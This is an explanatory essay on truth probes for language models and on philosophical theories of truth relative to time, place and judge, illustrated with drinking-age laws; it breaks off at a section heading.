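# Detecting model claims that were true somewhere or once but are not true here and now

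## Claims that depend on place and date, and how a truth probe works

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that people wrote in many countries over many years. They can therefore state something that is true in another place or was true at another time, but is false for the person asking. For example, "The legal drinking age is 18" is true in England now and was true in New York in 1980, but it is false in New York now.

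New York raised its minimum alcohol purchase age from 18 to 19 in December 1982 and to 21 in December 1985, according to the New York State Division of Alcoholism and Alcohol Abuse's *Alcohol Use by Young New Yorkers 1982-1986* (1987). The current statute, which appears in the New York State Senate's *Prohibited sales*, bars anyone from selling or giving alcohol to a person under 21, except to students whose courses require tasting.

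Whether a claim about the drinking age is true also depends on what "drinking age" means. In England, the British government's guide *Alcohol and young people* gives the age for buying alcohol as 18, but a 16-year-old eating with an adult may drink beer, wine or cider with the meal, and giving alcohol to a child under five is illegal. New York's law in the 1980s restricted supply but not possession. Here, "drinking age" means the age at which a shop or bar may sell you alcohol. A claim's index is the place, date and definition relative to which it is true or false.

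A wrong answer about the legal drinking age can be outdated, misplaced or fabricated. If a New Yorker asks today and the model answers 19, the claim is outdated, because 19 was the legal age in New York from late 1982 to late 1985. If someone in Manchester asks and the model answers 21, the claim is misplaced, because it is correct in the United States but wrong in England. If the model answers 37 to either of them, the claim is fabricated, because no known place, date or definition makes it right.

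These kinds can overlap. The answer 18, given to a New Yorker, is both outdated and misplaced, and the answer alone doesn't show whether it comes from old text about New York or from text about England. Whether an answer counts as "fabricated" also depends on how complete the records are. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) compared model answers about office-holders and owners with dated lists from Wikidata, a public database. They warn that when an answer matches no entry on the list, the list may just be incomplete.

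The difference matters to someone deciding whether to look an answer up. A model that is guessing will often spread its probability over many answers or answer differently on a second try. An outdated answer may show neither sign, because the training text may have repeated it for years while it was right. Elbadry and colleagues found that detectors built on correctness, uncertainty or consistency did little better than chance at identifying facts that had changed, while a drift probe, a classifier trained for that task, did much better. The next step also depends on the type of error. If a rule is outdated, the reader needs the current version of the same statute. If it is misplaced, specifying the place in the question may be enough, without a search. If it is fabricated, there may be nothing to find, and the rest of the answer deserves suspicion too.

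### Cutoffs, layers and activations

A company trains a model on a fixed body of text, which contains little or nothing from after a date called the training cutoff. Anthropic, which makes Claude, tells its users that it trained Claude Fable 5 on data up to January 2026 and that its models may lack later information. For developers, Anthropic's *Models overview* lists both a "training data cutoff" and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive. For one model, the training data cutoff is July 2025 and the reliable knowledge cutoff is February 2025. The model's knowledge of the months in between is less extensive, probably because people keep writing about an event long after it happens.

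A model can make outdated claims about facts that changed before its training cutoff, as well as after it. New York's drinking age last changed some forty years before any current model's cutoff, so a model that answers 18 has given the old rule even though its training text almost certainly contains the new one too.

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer revises each token's list using the tokens before it. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

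Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, worked with two small models from Meta, OPT-6.7b and Llama-2-7B. Both have 32 layers, and each layer produces a list of 4,096 numbers for every token, so a ten-token sentence produces about 1.3 million numbers before the model writes a word. Users never see these numbers, but anyone who runs the model on their own machine can save them.

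Azaria and Mitchell argue that a model's activations should carry information about truth because predicting the next words well requires some record of whether the last statement was true. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a text is fairly likely to explain that this is an old misconception; after "The Earth orbits the sun", it is more likely to turn to the other planets. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in a one-layer toy model trained on data in which true statements appear alongside true ones and false alongside false. The model first memorised individual facts and only much later came to separate true from false in its activations.

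By the same reasoning, training should reward a model for tracking where and when a text comes from, since a 1981 New York newspaper contains many other claims that were true there at the time. The toy model does not test this conjecture.

### Building a truth probe

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activation as input and returns a score for "true". Probing does not change the model. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the technique to Alain and Bengio, who trained simple classifiers on the activations of image-recognition networks.

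Azaria and Mitchell began by assembling 6,084 statements, labelled true or false, on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they generated the statements from a table. For example, one row gives the true statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and replacing its value with one from another row gives the false statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34".

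The next step is to run every statement through the model and save one activation for each, taken from a chosen layer and word position. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, chose these by experiment. They ran a model on a prompt ending in "The city of Toronto is in Canada. This statement is:", then on the same prompt with Chicago in place of Toronto. They copied single activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run to see which ones moved the answer from FALSE towards TRUE. The activations that did so were over the city's name, over the last word and full stop of the statement, and at the very end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. They took their activations from the full stop, where the model seems to gather information about the whole statement.

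Call the saved activation h. The simplest probe has a direction w, which is a list of weights as long as h, and a single number b, the bias. Its score is

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sigmoid function σ maps the total to the range from 0 to 1. Fitting means adjusting w and b until true statements score high and false ones low. The usual method, logistic regression, assigns a loss of −log p to each true statement and −log(1 − p) to each false one, and searches for the w and b with the smallest total loss.

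Suppose, for illustration, that an activation has two numbers instead of 4,096, with w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −0.5. A new statement with activation (2, −1) gives 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the probe classes it as true. A statement with activation (−1, 1) gives −1.5 and a score of about 0.18.

Marks and Tegmark also use a variant that requires no fitting, in which w is the difference between the average activation of the true statements and that of the false ones. This method is less prone than logistic regression to tilting w away from an unrelated feature that overlaps with truth.

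*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) trains a probe without labels. Its method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question answered both "yes" and "no", scores the two versions p⁺ and p⁻, and looks for the probe parameters w and b that minimise the average of [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)². The first term pushes the scores of a statement and its negation to add up to one, and the second keeps the probe from scoring everything 0.5.

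### Scoring the probe

Accuracy is the share of statements that a probe classifies correctly at a fixed threshold, usually 0.5. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case, here a true statement, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

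If three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2, there are six pairs of one true and one false statement. The true statement scores higher in five of them (the exception is 0.4 and 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is only 3 out of 5, because 0.4 and 0.6 are both on the wrong side of the threshold.

Azaria and Mitchell tested probes on 245 statements generated by OPT-6.7b. At the 28th layer, the probes had an accuracy of 64% and an AUROC of 0.76. They classified about 70% of the statements as true, when roughly half were. Raising the threshold to about 0.88, a value chosen on a separate portion of the statements, increased accuracy to 71%.

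AUROC can also fall below 0.5. At 0, the probe ranks every false sentence above every true one. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports values near 0 for some early-layer probes on sentences containing "not".

### What the 2023 papers found

For their main result, Azaria and Mitchell trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so that a probe could not succeed just by learning what true sentences about one topic look like. Their classifier was a small neural network, which is a little more flexible than a probe that uses a single direction. With the best layer, its average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama-2-7B. For Llama-2-7B, accuracy was 92% on cities but only 69% on chemical elements, perhaps because the model's training text has more about cities. Showing OPT-6.7b a few labelled examples and asking it directly whether statements were true gave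 about 54%. The network could fit 86.4% of its training data with the real labels but only 62.5% when the researchers shuffled them, which is decent evidence that it was learning some structure and not just memorising.

Marks and Tegmark tested whether that structure was linear, meaning that a single direction in the activations represents it. They plotted Llama-2 activations along the two directions of greatest variation, and in the larger models true and false statements formed visibly separate clusters. The probes also worked across subjects. For the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" classified statements about Spanish–English translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy.

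They then added the direction to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model's answer moved towards TRUE, on a scale where 1 means the model is as confident as it is about a true statement. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a difference-of-means direction from the city statements scored 0.77. A logistic-regression direction from the same statements scored 0.13, although the two kinds of probe classified about equally well.

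A probe's high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model uses what the probe detects. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) make this point about probes in general in *Cognitive Dissonance*. They also compared probing a model with asking it directly. On one set of factual claims, the probe was right 71% of the time and GPT-J's own answers were right 50% of the time. On a set of yes-no questions, the gap was under one percentage point. They attribute much of the probes' advantage to better-calibrated confidence.

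Levinstein and Herrmann showed in 2023 that probes like Azaria and Mitchell's failed on negated sentences. Marks and Tegmark found that training on statements together with their opposites helped. Later tests, including *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), still found that probes transferred unevenly from one kind of data to another.

### What the labels meant

All of this depends on the labels, and the researchers picked statements that were easy to label. Azaria and Mitchell wanted a clear true or false for each sentence, and dropped 48 scientific facts because an annotator had questioned the classification. Marks and Tegmark required their own statements to be "simple, uncontroversial, and unambiguous". Starting with easy statements is sensible, since a probe's failure on a hard question might only reflect the model's ignorance. But Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that such statements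 cannot separate "true" from "widely believed".

The datasets used to train and test truth probes can do little to separate claims that are true somewhere or at some time from claims that are true here and now. Some of their statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", are false everywhere and always, but the truth of others depends on place, date or context. The city data label "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" as true, although Russia has controlled and claimed Sevastopol since 2014 while most governments regard it as Ukrainian. "Meta Platforms has headquarters in United States" came from a 2022 list of companies, so it could become outdated. "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", labeled true in an older collection that Marks and Tegmark used for testing, is true in botany but not in cooking. Azaria and Mitchell noticed that all three of their judges had marked "Lima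 gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, though it is true in winter.

Truthfulness tests also contain such cases. TruthfulQA, a standard set of 817 questions, includes one about what US law forbids people to do to a flag. *Truth Knows No Language* (Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu et al., 2025) classes that question as dependent on country and date, since laws can change, and notes that many of the other questions concern English-speaking countries, especially the United States.

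*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) points out that labels of this sort reflect the labeller's view of the world. An annotator in London would mark "The legal drinking age is 18" true, while one in Albany would mark it false. Contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels, has the same problem. Its loss is zero when the sentence scores 1 and its negation 0, as in England, and also when the scores are reversed, as in New York.

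*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) concludes that finding out what a probe measures requires test cases where the properties it might be measuring give different answers. Uncontroversial statements provide very few such cases. "Baghdad is in China" is false for the labeller, in every other country and in every year on record, so a probe can classify it correctly without distinguishing among these standards. When a sentence in the 2023 data named no place or date, a "true" label did not specify where, when or by whose definition it was true.

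## Philosophical accounts of truth relative to a time, a place or a judge

Around 1897, the logician Gottlob Frege discussed the sentence "The total number of inhabitants of the German Empire is 52000000". Like many of the statements that researchers use to train truth probes, it gives no date. Frege held that it therefore does not express a complete thought. If the speaker adds a time, such as noon on 1 January 1897, the thought is permanently true or false. Brogaard (2012) quotes this passage in *Transient Truths*, which she wrote to challenge Frege's view. She calls that view the orthodoxy in analytic philosophy.

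The dispute is about propositions, which are what people say or believe, as distinct from the words they use. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiß" express the same proposition. Philosophers also take propositions to be what people agree or disagree about, and what they communicate in conversation. Suppose a barman in London says "The legal drinking age is 18" today, and a barman in Albany, New York, said the same sentence in 1980. Both are right, but it is much less clear whether they said the same thing, or what became false in Albany when New York raised the age.

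### Context and circumstance

Kaplan (1977), in *Demonstratives*, began with indexicals, words such as "I", "here" and "now" whose reference depends on who says them, where and when. If he says "I was insulted yesterday" today and you say it tomorrow, you use the same English words with the same English meaning, but you say different things. Kaplan therefore distinguished two kinds of meaning. The character of an expression is the rule that a competent speaker knows, such as the rule that "I" refers to whoever is speaking or writing. The content is what someone says by using the expression on a particular occasion. He represented both as functions:

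character: context of utterance → content

content: circumstance of evaluation → truth value

The context of utterance is the situation in which someone speaks, including the speaker, place and time. A circumstance of evaluation is a real or imagined situation against which we judge whether what they said is true. It usually includes a possible world (a complete way things might have gone) and a time.

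The context in which a sentence is said can differ from the circumstances in which its truth is judged. Suppose a woman in Albany says in 1980, "I am old enough to buy beer here." In that context, "I" refers to her and "here" refers to Albany. We can then ask whether what she said would still have been true if the legislature had raised the age in 1979. That question is about her and Albany, even if in the imagined case she is in Ohio and nobody is saying anything.

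Anyone who understands Kaplan's best-known example, "I am here now", knows that a speaker can't utter it falsely. He and other logicians had earlier tried to use a single list of features: a world w, a person x, a place p and a time t. On that scheme, the sentence is true relative to a list if x is at p at time t in w. Many lists don't meet this condition, so the scheme wrongly treats the sentence like "David Kaplan is in Portland on 26 March 1977", which one would have to check.

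An obvious repair, excluding the lists in which x is not at p at t, makes "I am here now" true relative to every remaining list, but it also makes "Necessarily, I am here now" true. This is because logicians count "necessarily S" as true when S is true relative to every list. The second sentence should be false, since Kaplan, who was presenting the paper in Portland, could have been working in his garden.

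Kaplan's solution was to use two lists, one for the context and one for the circumstance. Only the context list must be proper, since a speaker is always at the place and time of speaking. In the context of his talk, the content of "I am here now" was that Kaplan was in Portland on 26 March 1977. That content is true in the circumstance of the talk and false in a circumstance where he stayed in his garden. The sentence is therefore true whenever anyone utters it, even though what they say could have been false.

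In a footnote, Kaplan mentions the awkward case of a person who records "I am not here now" on a telephone answering machine. The person is at home while recording it, yet callers hear something true, and Kaplan takes "now" to refer to the time of playback. A language model's training text contains many sentences like this, written at one time and read at another. When a 1981 newspaper gives the drinking age as "now 18", the writer means 1981, but a person who gets the same words from a model in 2026 will take "now" to mean 2026.

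*Index, Context, and Content* (David Lewis, 1980) explains why a theory of meaning needs both contexts and indices. For Lewis, a context is a whole situation in which someone speaks, with countless features. An index is a short list of features that a theorist picks out, and these features need not come from the same situation. For example, an index could combine a speaker with a time before his birth and a world where he never lived.

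Indices are necessary because some phrases shift one feature of a situation and leave the others alone. *Binding, Compositionality, and Semantic Values* (Glanzberg and King, 2019) lists Lewis's examples. "Somewhere the sun is shining" shifts the place, "There have been dogs" shifts the time, "Aunts must be women" shifts the possible world, and "Strictly speaking, France is not hexagonal" shifts the standard of precision. Contexts can't be shifted one feature at a time. If you move a conversation back two centuries and change nothing else, the result is not a conversation, because the speakers weren't alive then. But indices can't replace contexts, since nobody is likely to think of every feature of a situation on which truth might depend.

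Lewis's index is a list ⟨t, l, s, w⟩ of time, location, standard of precision and world. For a claim about the drinking age, the date corresponds to t and the place to l. The definition of "drinking age" corresponds roughly to s, although a definition that covers sales and one that covers possession differ in more than strictness. For ordinary factual questions, w is the actual world.

When a speaker leaves a feature out, the context supplies it. If someone in London says "The legal drinking age is 18" in 2026, the context supplies London and 2026. If they instead say "In New York in 1980, the legal drinking age was 18", the added phrase replaces both the place and the time.

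### Can one proposition be true in 1980 and false today?

Arthur Prior, who developed the logic of tense in the 1950s, remarked that half the time he had forgotten the date and had to look it up to write cheques, yet people still understood him. He concluded that what we believe often has no date in it and can change from true to false.

In Prior's logic, tenses are operators, which attach to a sentence to make a new sentence, as "it is not the case that" does. He wrote P for "it was the case that" and F for "it will be the case that". Briggs and Forbes (2019) read them as "At some past time" and "At some future time". Their truth clauses are:

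Pp is true at time t if and only if p is true at some time t′ earlier than t.

Fp is true at time t if and only if p is true at some time t′ later than t.

Let p be "The legal drinking age in New York is 18". It was true in 1980 and is false in 2026, so Pp ("it was the case that p") is true in 2026. If q is "The legal drinking age in New York is 37", then q is false at every date on record, so Pq is false.

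These operators can define two of the errors a model can make exactly. A claim p is outdated if p is false and Pp is true. It is misplaced if p is false and "somewhere, p" is true, where "somewhere" is the place operator from Lewis's list.

Richard (1982), in *Tense, Propositions, and Meanings*, defines the two sides of the dispute that followed. Temporalists hold that English sentences typically express propositions whose truth value can change. On their view, "Nixon is president" expresses the same proposition in 1970 and 2026, which was true then and is false now. Eternalists hold that the sentence implicitly refers to the time of speaking, so it expresses a different proposition at each time, and each of these is either always true or always false.

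For a temporalist, a single claim about New York's drinking age was true in 1980 and later became false. For an eternalist, the sentence used to make that claim expressed a proposition about 1980, which is still true, and now expresses a different proposition about today, which is false, so nothing became false. The phrase "a claim that was true and is now false" is temporalist wording, and an eternalist would speak of a sentence that used to express a truth.

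Kaplan supported the temporalist side by arguing that if tenses are operators on propositions, the propositions must be neutral about time. Suppose he says "I am writing" and the time is part of what he says. The content is then that David Kaplan is writing at 10 a.m. on 26 March 1977. A dated proposition has the same truth value at every time, so putting "it was the case that" in front of it doesn't change its truth value. "Nixon was president" would then never differ in truth value from "Nixon is president", but it does.

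Kaplan regarded the choice of operators as largely "a matter of language engineering". He noted that adding "here" and "now" to a sentence gives the traditional kind of proposition, which includes a place and time.

Richard accepted that no operator on dated propositions could function as a past tense, but he denied that tenses have to operate on propositions. They could instead operate on a sentence's meaning, the rule that assigns a proposition to each context (Kaplan's character). "It was the case that Nixon is president" is then true today because the rule for "Nixon is president", applied to a time such as 1970, gives a true proposition. Richard also built two versions of a temporalist logic, one in which tenses operate on propositions and one in which they operate on meanings, and found that the same formulas are valid in both. The logic of tense therefore gives no reason to insist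 on undated propositions.

### What people keep believing

Richard attacked temporalism in a 1981 paper with an argument about memory. During Nixon's presidency, Mary believed that he was president. Even if she has never given up a belief, it does not follow that she now believes Nixon is president.

Brogaard describes a problem for temporalists. Suppose Mary once believed the undated proposition that Nixon is president, and she still believes every proposition she believed in the past. On the temporalist's account, it follows that she now thinks Nixon is in office. An eternalist avoids this result by saying that Mary believed that Nixon is president at that past time. If she still believes that, she has a correct belief about history.

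Temporalists could say that keeping a belief means coming to believe its past-tense version, such as that Nixon was president. Richard replied with a case in which Mary expects Bush to win an election, then loses confidence in him a couple of years later and gives up that belief. She would still agree that it was once the case that Bush would win, because she used to believe it and remembers that earlier time. So the past-tense version is too unspecific to distinguish a belief she kept from one she dropped. Temporalists could also say that a belief acquires a date when someone retains it, but Richard asked why they wouldn't then admit that it had a date all along.

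Brogaard answers that Richard's argument about Mary and Nixon is valid, and she offers two explanations for why it looks invalid. In "Mary believed that Nixon was president", the word "was" is there only to agree grammatically with "believed", and people forget to drop it when they reach the conclusion. They may also hear "believes" as "truly believes", and it doesn't follow that Mary has a true belief about who is president now.

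To test the second explanation, she asked people without philosophical training about similar arguments in which the belief was obviously false from the start. In one, John believed yesterday that Arnold Schwarzenegger was president of the United States, and today he believes whatever he believed yesterday. Her informants accepted the inference that John believes today that Schwarzenegger is president. An eternalist should reject it, since John could believe that Schwarzenegger was president yesterday without believing that he is president today. The evidence is informal, and an eternalist can reply that people use the phrase "believing the same thing" loosely.

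Brogaard discusses a case from G. W. Fitch that is harder for temporalists to explain. On 1 March, Mary tells John on the phone that she is in Boston. A month later they meet at a conference in Portland. He asks whether she believed what she said on the phone, and she answers, "Yes, and I still believe it." She plainly doesn't think she is still in Boston.

Brogaard therefore allows two ways of keeping a belief. The primary way is to keep believing the same proposition. The secondary way is to believe a past-tense version of it, usually with a landmark such as "when we spoke on the phone" or "in my first year of college". Landmarks answer Richard's objection about the election, because Mary can believe that Bush's victory was still in the future at one time and not at another.

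People who give outdated answers have often failed to change a belief from the present tense to the past. A New Yorker who left the state in 1981 and still gives the drinking age as 18 should have moved from "it is 18" to "it was 18 when I lived there". An eternalist would instead say that he inferred a false belief about 2026 from a true one about 1981. The first description suggests that his memory contains an undated "18", and the second that it contains a dated "18" and a separate assumption that such rules seldom change. Brogaard thinks that human memory rarely stores exact dates, but language models may store facts differently.

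### Whether tenses are operators at all

Lewis used a shifting index and held that people believe and assert dated propositions. He inferred that the meaning a sentence contributes to longer sentences cannot be a proposition, because tense operators require that meaning to vary with time. In reply, Jeffrey King's *Tense, Modality, and Semantic Values* (2003) denied that tenses are operators and argued that they behave more like pronouns that refer to times.

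Glanzberg and King review the linguistic evidence, including the linguist Barbara Partee's example "I didn't turn the stove off". Prior's operator allows two analyses of it. On the first, there was some past time when the speaker was not turning off the stove, which is trivially true. On the second, she never turned it off, which is almost certainly false if she has cooked on it before. She means that she didn't turn it off on one particular occasion, perhaps this morning before leaving the house. The past tense refers to that time much as "he" can refer to a particular man. In "Whenever John came in, Sue left", the time of Sue's leaving varies with the time of John's arrival, just as the reference of "his" can vary in "Every man loves his mother".

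A claim can depend on more than one time. In "Every fugitive is now in jail", the noun and the verb refer to different times, because the people were fugitives earlier and are in jail now. A list with only one slot for time is therefore a simplification.

If tenses are pronouns or quantifiers over times, the index no longer needs a time, and a sentence in context can express a dated proposition. King argues similarly about places. Glanzberg and King call their case empirical, since they accept that a language could have tense operators but don't think English does. They also concede that the evidence is not conclusive, because Max Cresswell showed that sufficiently elaborate operators can express whatever quantifiers over times can.

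Ninan, in *Propositions, Semantic Values, and Rigidity*, accepts King's account of tense but not the conclusion that he draws from it. Take "Elliott was in Japan". Writing λw for "a function that takes a world w" and t_c for the time of utterance, one can give the sentence either of these values:

λw. there is a time t′ < t_c such that Elliott is in Japan at t′ in w

λw. λt. there is a time t′ < t such that Elliott is in Japan at t′ in w

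Both contain a quantifier over times, as King's account requires. The first has the time of utterance filled in, so its truth value never changes. The second has an empty slot for a time, so it can be false in one year and true in a later one. The grammar of tense alone doesn't determine which is right.

Ninan also doubts that the dispute matters much, because Lewis's theory, given a sentence and its context, yields the same dated proposition that King's theory assigns directly. Brogaard agrees that temporalism and eternalism give the same truth conditions to ordinary tensed sentences, and that they differ only over reports of what people believe, say or hope. This helps anyone who wants to catch outdated claims, since both sides classify "The legal drinking age is 18", said in Albany in 2026, as false.

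### Places that nobody mentions, and the word "now"

In *Thought without Representation* (1986), John Perry described his son looking out of a window in Palo Alto, California, and saying, "It is raining". The remark was true only if it was raining in Palo Alto, yet none of its words referred to Palo Alto. Perry called the place an "unarticulated constituent", a part of the proposition that corresponds to no part of the sentence.

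Kaplan had used the same sentence as an example of neutral content. He thought one could ask whether what somebody says with "It is raining" would be true in Pakistan. On Perry's account, the boy's claim was about Palo Alto, so the weather in Pakistan doesn't affect whether it is true.

Perry took this further by imagining a country, Z-land, whose inhabitants never travel or hear about other places. They have no name for their country and don't need one. When they say "It is raining", they are right if it is raining in Z-land, even though they never think about Z-land. A New York shop assistant could know the drinking age in the same way. She can rely on "You have to be 21" without thinking about New York, until she takes a job in Manchester, England, where the legal age is 18. If most of a model's training text about drinking ages is American, the model may similarly have learned "21" without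 linking it to a country.

Perry described a further problem, concerning time, in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). A professor wants to attend a department meeting and has known all morning that it starts at noon. At noon he is still sitting in his office, but then he gets up and hurries out. To explain why he moves, one has to say that he came to believe that the meeting starts now. His belief that it starts at noon can't explain the change, because he already had it. Although "now" and "noon" refer to the same time, only a belief that he would express with "now" makes him leave.

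In another of Perry's examples, Rudolf Lingens has lost his memory and is wandering around the Stanford University library. As Brogaard tells the story, he reads a self-updating biography of himself and learns from it that Rudolf Lingens is lost in the Stanford library. However much he reads, he won't know that he is Lingens or that he is in that library. In a handbook chapter, Brogaard points out that such puzzles about "I" are just like the ones about "now", so they aren't specifically about time, which makes them poor evidence for temporalism.

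Still, a model needs more than dated facts to know what is true now. Suppose it has stored the fact that a governor's term ends in January 2027. To answer "Who is the governor?" in March 2027, it also needs some indication that January 2027 has passed. Like the professor, it could know the right date without realizing that the date has arrived. More dated facts wouldn't help, since even a complete list of governors and their terms doesn't include today's date.

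### Truth for the person who is judging

On all the accounts so far, the speaker's situation determines which time, place and standard matter, unless the sentence names others. John MacFarlane argues that for some sentences the judge's situation also matters. Philosophers disagree about how widely truth varies with the speaker's situation. According to Ball's *What is Semantic Content?*, some hold that words such as "tall", "flat" and "knows" are sensitive to context, while others say they are relative to an assessment instead.

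MacFarlane's *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014) develops that second idea. He distinguishes a context of use, in which someone makes a claim, from a context of assessment, in which someone judges it. Truth then has this form:

S is true as used at c₁ and assessed from c₂.

On MacFarlane's view, if Ann says "Liquorice is tasty", her statement can be true as Ann assesses it and false as Bob assesses it, because each applies their own taste. If Ann later comes to hate liquorice, her old statement is false as she now assesses it, and she ought to take it back if challenged.

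Whether a claim about the future is true may depend on when it is assessed. Deflorio and Frigerio (2023) consider a case in which nothing about the world on Monday settles Tuesday's weather. On Monday someone says "It will rain tomorrow", and on Tuesday it rains. Many theories imply that the claim was not true on Monday, since the matter was still open, but on Tuesday many people would say that it was. MacFarlane holds that the claim is not true as assessed on Monday but is true as assessed on Tuesday. Patrick Todd and Brian Rabern have argued against holding both that the future is open and that later events can make an earlier prediction true in this way.

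Retraction provides a test of whether claims about the legal drinking age are assessment-sensitive. A New Yorker who said in 1980 that the age was 18 has nothing to retract in 2026, because he was right and the law changed afterwards. Similarly, someone in London should not call a sign in an Albany shop false because it gives the age as 21. The speaker's date and place are enough to determine whether such a claim is true, and adding the judge's date and place would turn correct statements into errors.

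A change of definition is a better candidate. An astronomer who said "Pluto is a planet" in 1990 was using the word in the accepted way, but in 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition that excludes Pluto. Some people would now say the astronomer was mistaken, and others that he was right by the definition of the time. They disagree about whose definition to apply, and learning more about 1990 wouldn't settle that. Whether an overruled decision was ever the law is a similar question.

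Herman Cappelen and John Hawthorne reject relative truth. In *Relativism and Monadic Truth* (2009), they defend five claims that they call Simplicity. The first is that propositions are just true or just false, not true or false relative to a time, place or judge. According to the other four, these propositions are what sentences express in context and what people believe, assert and agree about.

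One of their objections is about agreement. If two people sincerely utter the same sentence and a third person can't correctly report that they agree, that is evidence that they said different things. Suppose one person says "It is raining" in Palo Alto and another says it in Seattle, each about the local weather. It would be wrong to report that they agree that it is raining. But if what they said was neutral about place, they accepted the same proposition, and it's hard to see why that wouldn't count as agreement. On the same assumption, a Londoner who says that the drinking age is 18 and a New Yorker who says that it is 21 would be contradicting each other, even though each is right about the local law.

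This is a strong objection to neutral contents for rain and drinking ages. It is weaker against MacFarlane's account of taste, where people do talk as if they disagree, and Cappelen and Hawthorne have to explain away that appearance. MacFarlane denies that two people disagree whenever one accepts a proposition and the other rejects it. He also requires that they cannot both be accurate, and the Londoner and the New Yorker can both be accurate.

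*Dyadic Truth* offers a way to keep relative propositions while respecting the intuition behind Simplicity. On this view, a particular belief or assertion, held or made at some time and place, can be true without qualification, while a proposition is true or false only of a situation. The Londoner's and the New Yorker's assertions are then both simply true. This view also suits marking chatbot answers, because a person can mark an answer to a particular user on a particular day as true or false without deciding whether the proposition includes a date.

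### What a truth signal would have to take as input

The table applies each account to the sentence "The legal drinking age is 18".

| Account | What the speaker says | What its truth depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | The age is 18, with no place or date | The place and time of evaluation |
| Prior, Brogaard | The age is 18, typically with no date | The time of evaluation |
| Richard, King | The age is 18 at the time of speaking | The facts at that time, whenever one asks |
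| Lewis | A dated proposition, which the context yields from an undated sentence meaning | The facts at the speaker's place and time |
| Perry | The age is 18 in a place that no word names | The law of that place |
| MacFarlane | The same as for Kaplan, if the sentence is not assessment-sensitive | The judge's standpoint as well, if it is |
| Cappelen and Hawthorne | A complete proposition about one place and time | Nothing beyond the facts |

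A truth signal could work from the sentence alone if the sentence stated everything its truth depends on. "In New York on 1 July 1980, the minimum age for buying alcohol was 18" comes close to doing this. Kaplan's example is "All persons alive in 1977 will have died by 2077", which expresses the same proposition whoever says it and whenever they say it. He observed that such sentences are useful to people who want to leave historical records.

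Every account requires context as well as the words to assess "The legal drinking age is 18". Temporalists need the date to evaluate what the speaker said, while eternalists need it earlier, to work out what the speaker said. Context is still necessary if truth is absolute, as Cappelen and Hawthorne hold, because the words alone don't determine which complete proposition is at issue. For a chatbot, the relevant context would include the date of the conversation and the place the user is asking about. Perry's examples show that the chatbot must also recognize the date as today's, not just as a date somewhere in the prompt.

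If MacFarlane is right about some sentences, a truth signal for them would need the standpoint of the person judging as a third input. For "Pluto is a planet" in a 1990 astronomy book, that input would be whether the reader wants the book judged by the 1990 definition or today's.

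## What a single truth score can and cannot express

Suppose someone gives a model the sentence "The legal drinking age is 18" in a prompt that mentions no place or date. A model with fixed weights produces the same activations from the same tokens, so a truth probe gives the sentence the same score for a user in London as for one in Albany.

Let p be the share of users for whom the sentence is true at the index they have in mind. At any threshold, the probe classes the sentence as true for all users or false for all users. "True" is right for a share p of users and "false" for a share 1 − p, so accuracy cannot exceed max(p, 1 − p). If 60 out of 100 users mean England, where the sentence is true, and 40 mean New York, where it is false, accuracy cannot exceed 60%. The AUROC is 0.5 because all 100 cases have the same score, which makes every comparison a tie.

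A more powerful classifier would have the same ceiling, since it would use the same activation. The ceiling for a test set is the average of the ceilings for its sentences. If half the sentences have the same truth value for everyone and half have p = 0.6, no probe can score above 80%. An experimenter might attribute the missing 20 points to gaps in the model's knowledge, but more knowledge would not recover them.

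A probe can also report a score without applying a threshold. Under the loss used in logistic regression, the best single score for these 100 users is 0.6, with an average loss of about 0.67, compared with about 0.98 for a score of 0.9. But 0.6 is also the right score for a claim that is true for everyone or false for everyone, such as the date of a battle, when the chance that it is true, given the activation, is 60%. The score alone doesn't show whether a chatbot should ask where the user is, as in the drinking-age case, or look up the date, as in the battle case.

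One remedy is a third label, such as "neither", which Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used for synthetic statements that simulate gaps in a model's knowledge. They say researchers still need to check whether such statements capture how models represent ambiguous or context-dependent facts.

Naming the place removes the 60% limit only if the score changes with the place. An experimenter can test this by putting "I live in London" or "I live in Albany" before the sentence and comparing the scores. If they are equal, the limit still applies. The place must also come before the token the probe reads, because later words cannot affect an earlier token's activation. The activation at "18" is the same in "The legal drinking age is 18 in New York" and "The legal drinking age is 18 in England", so a probe that reads that token must give both sentences the same score.

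### What a low score leaves out

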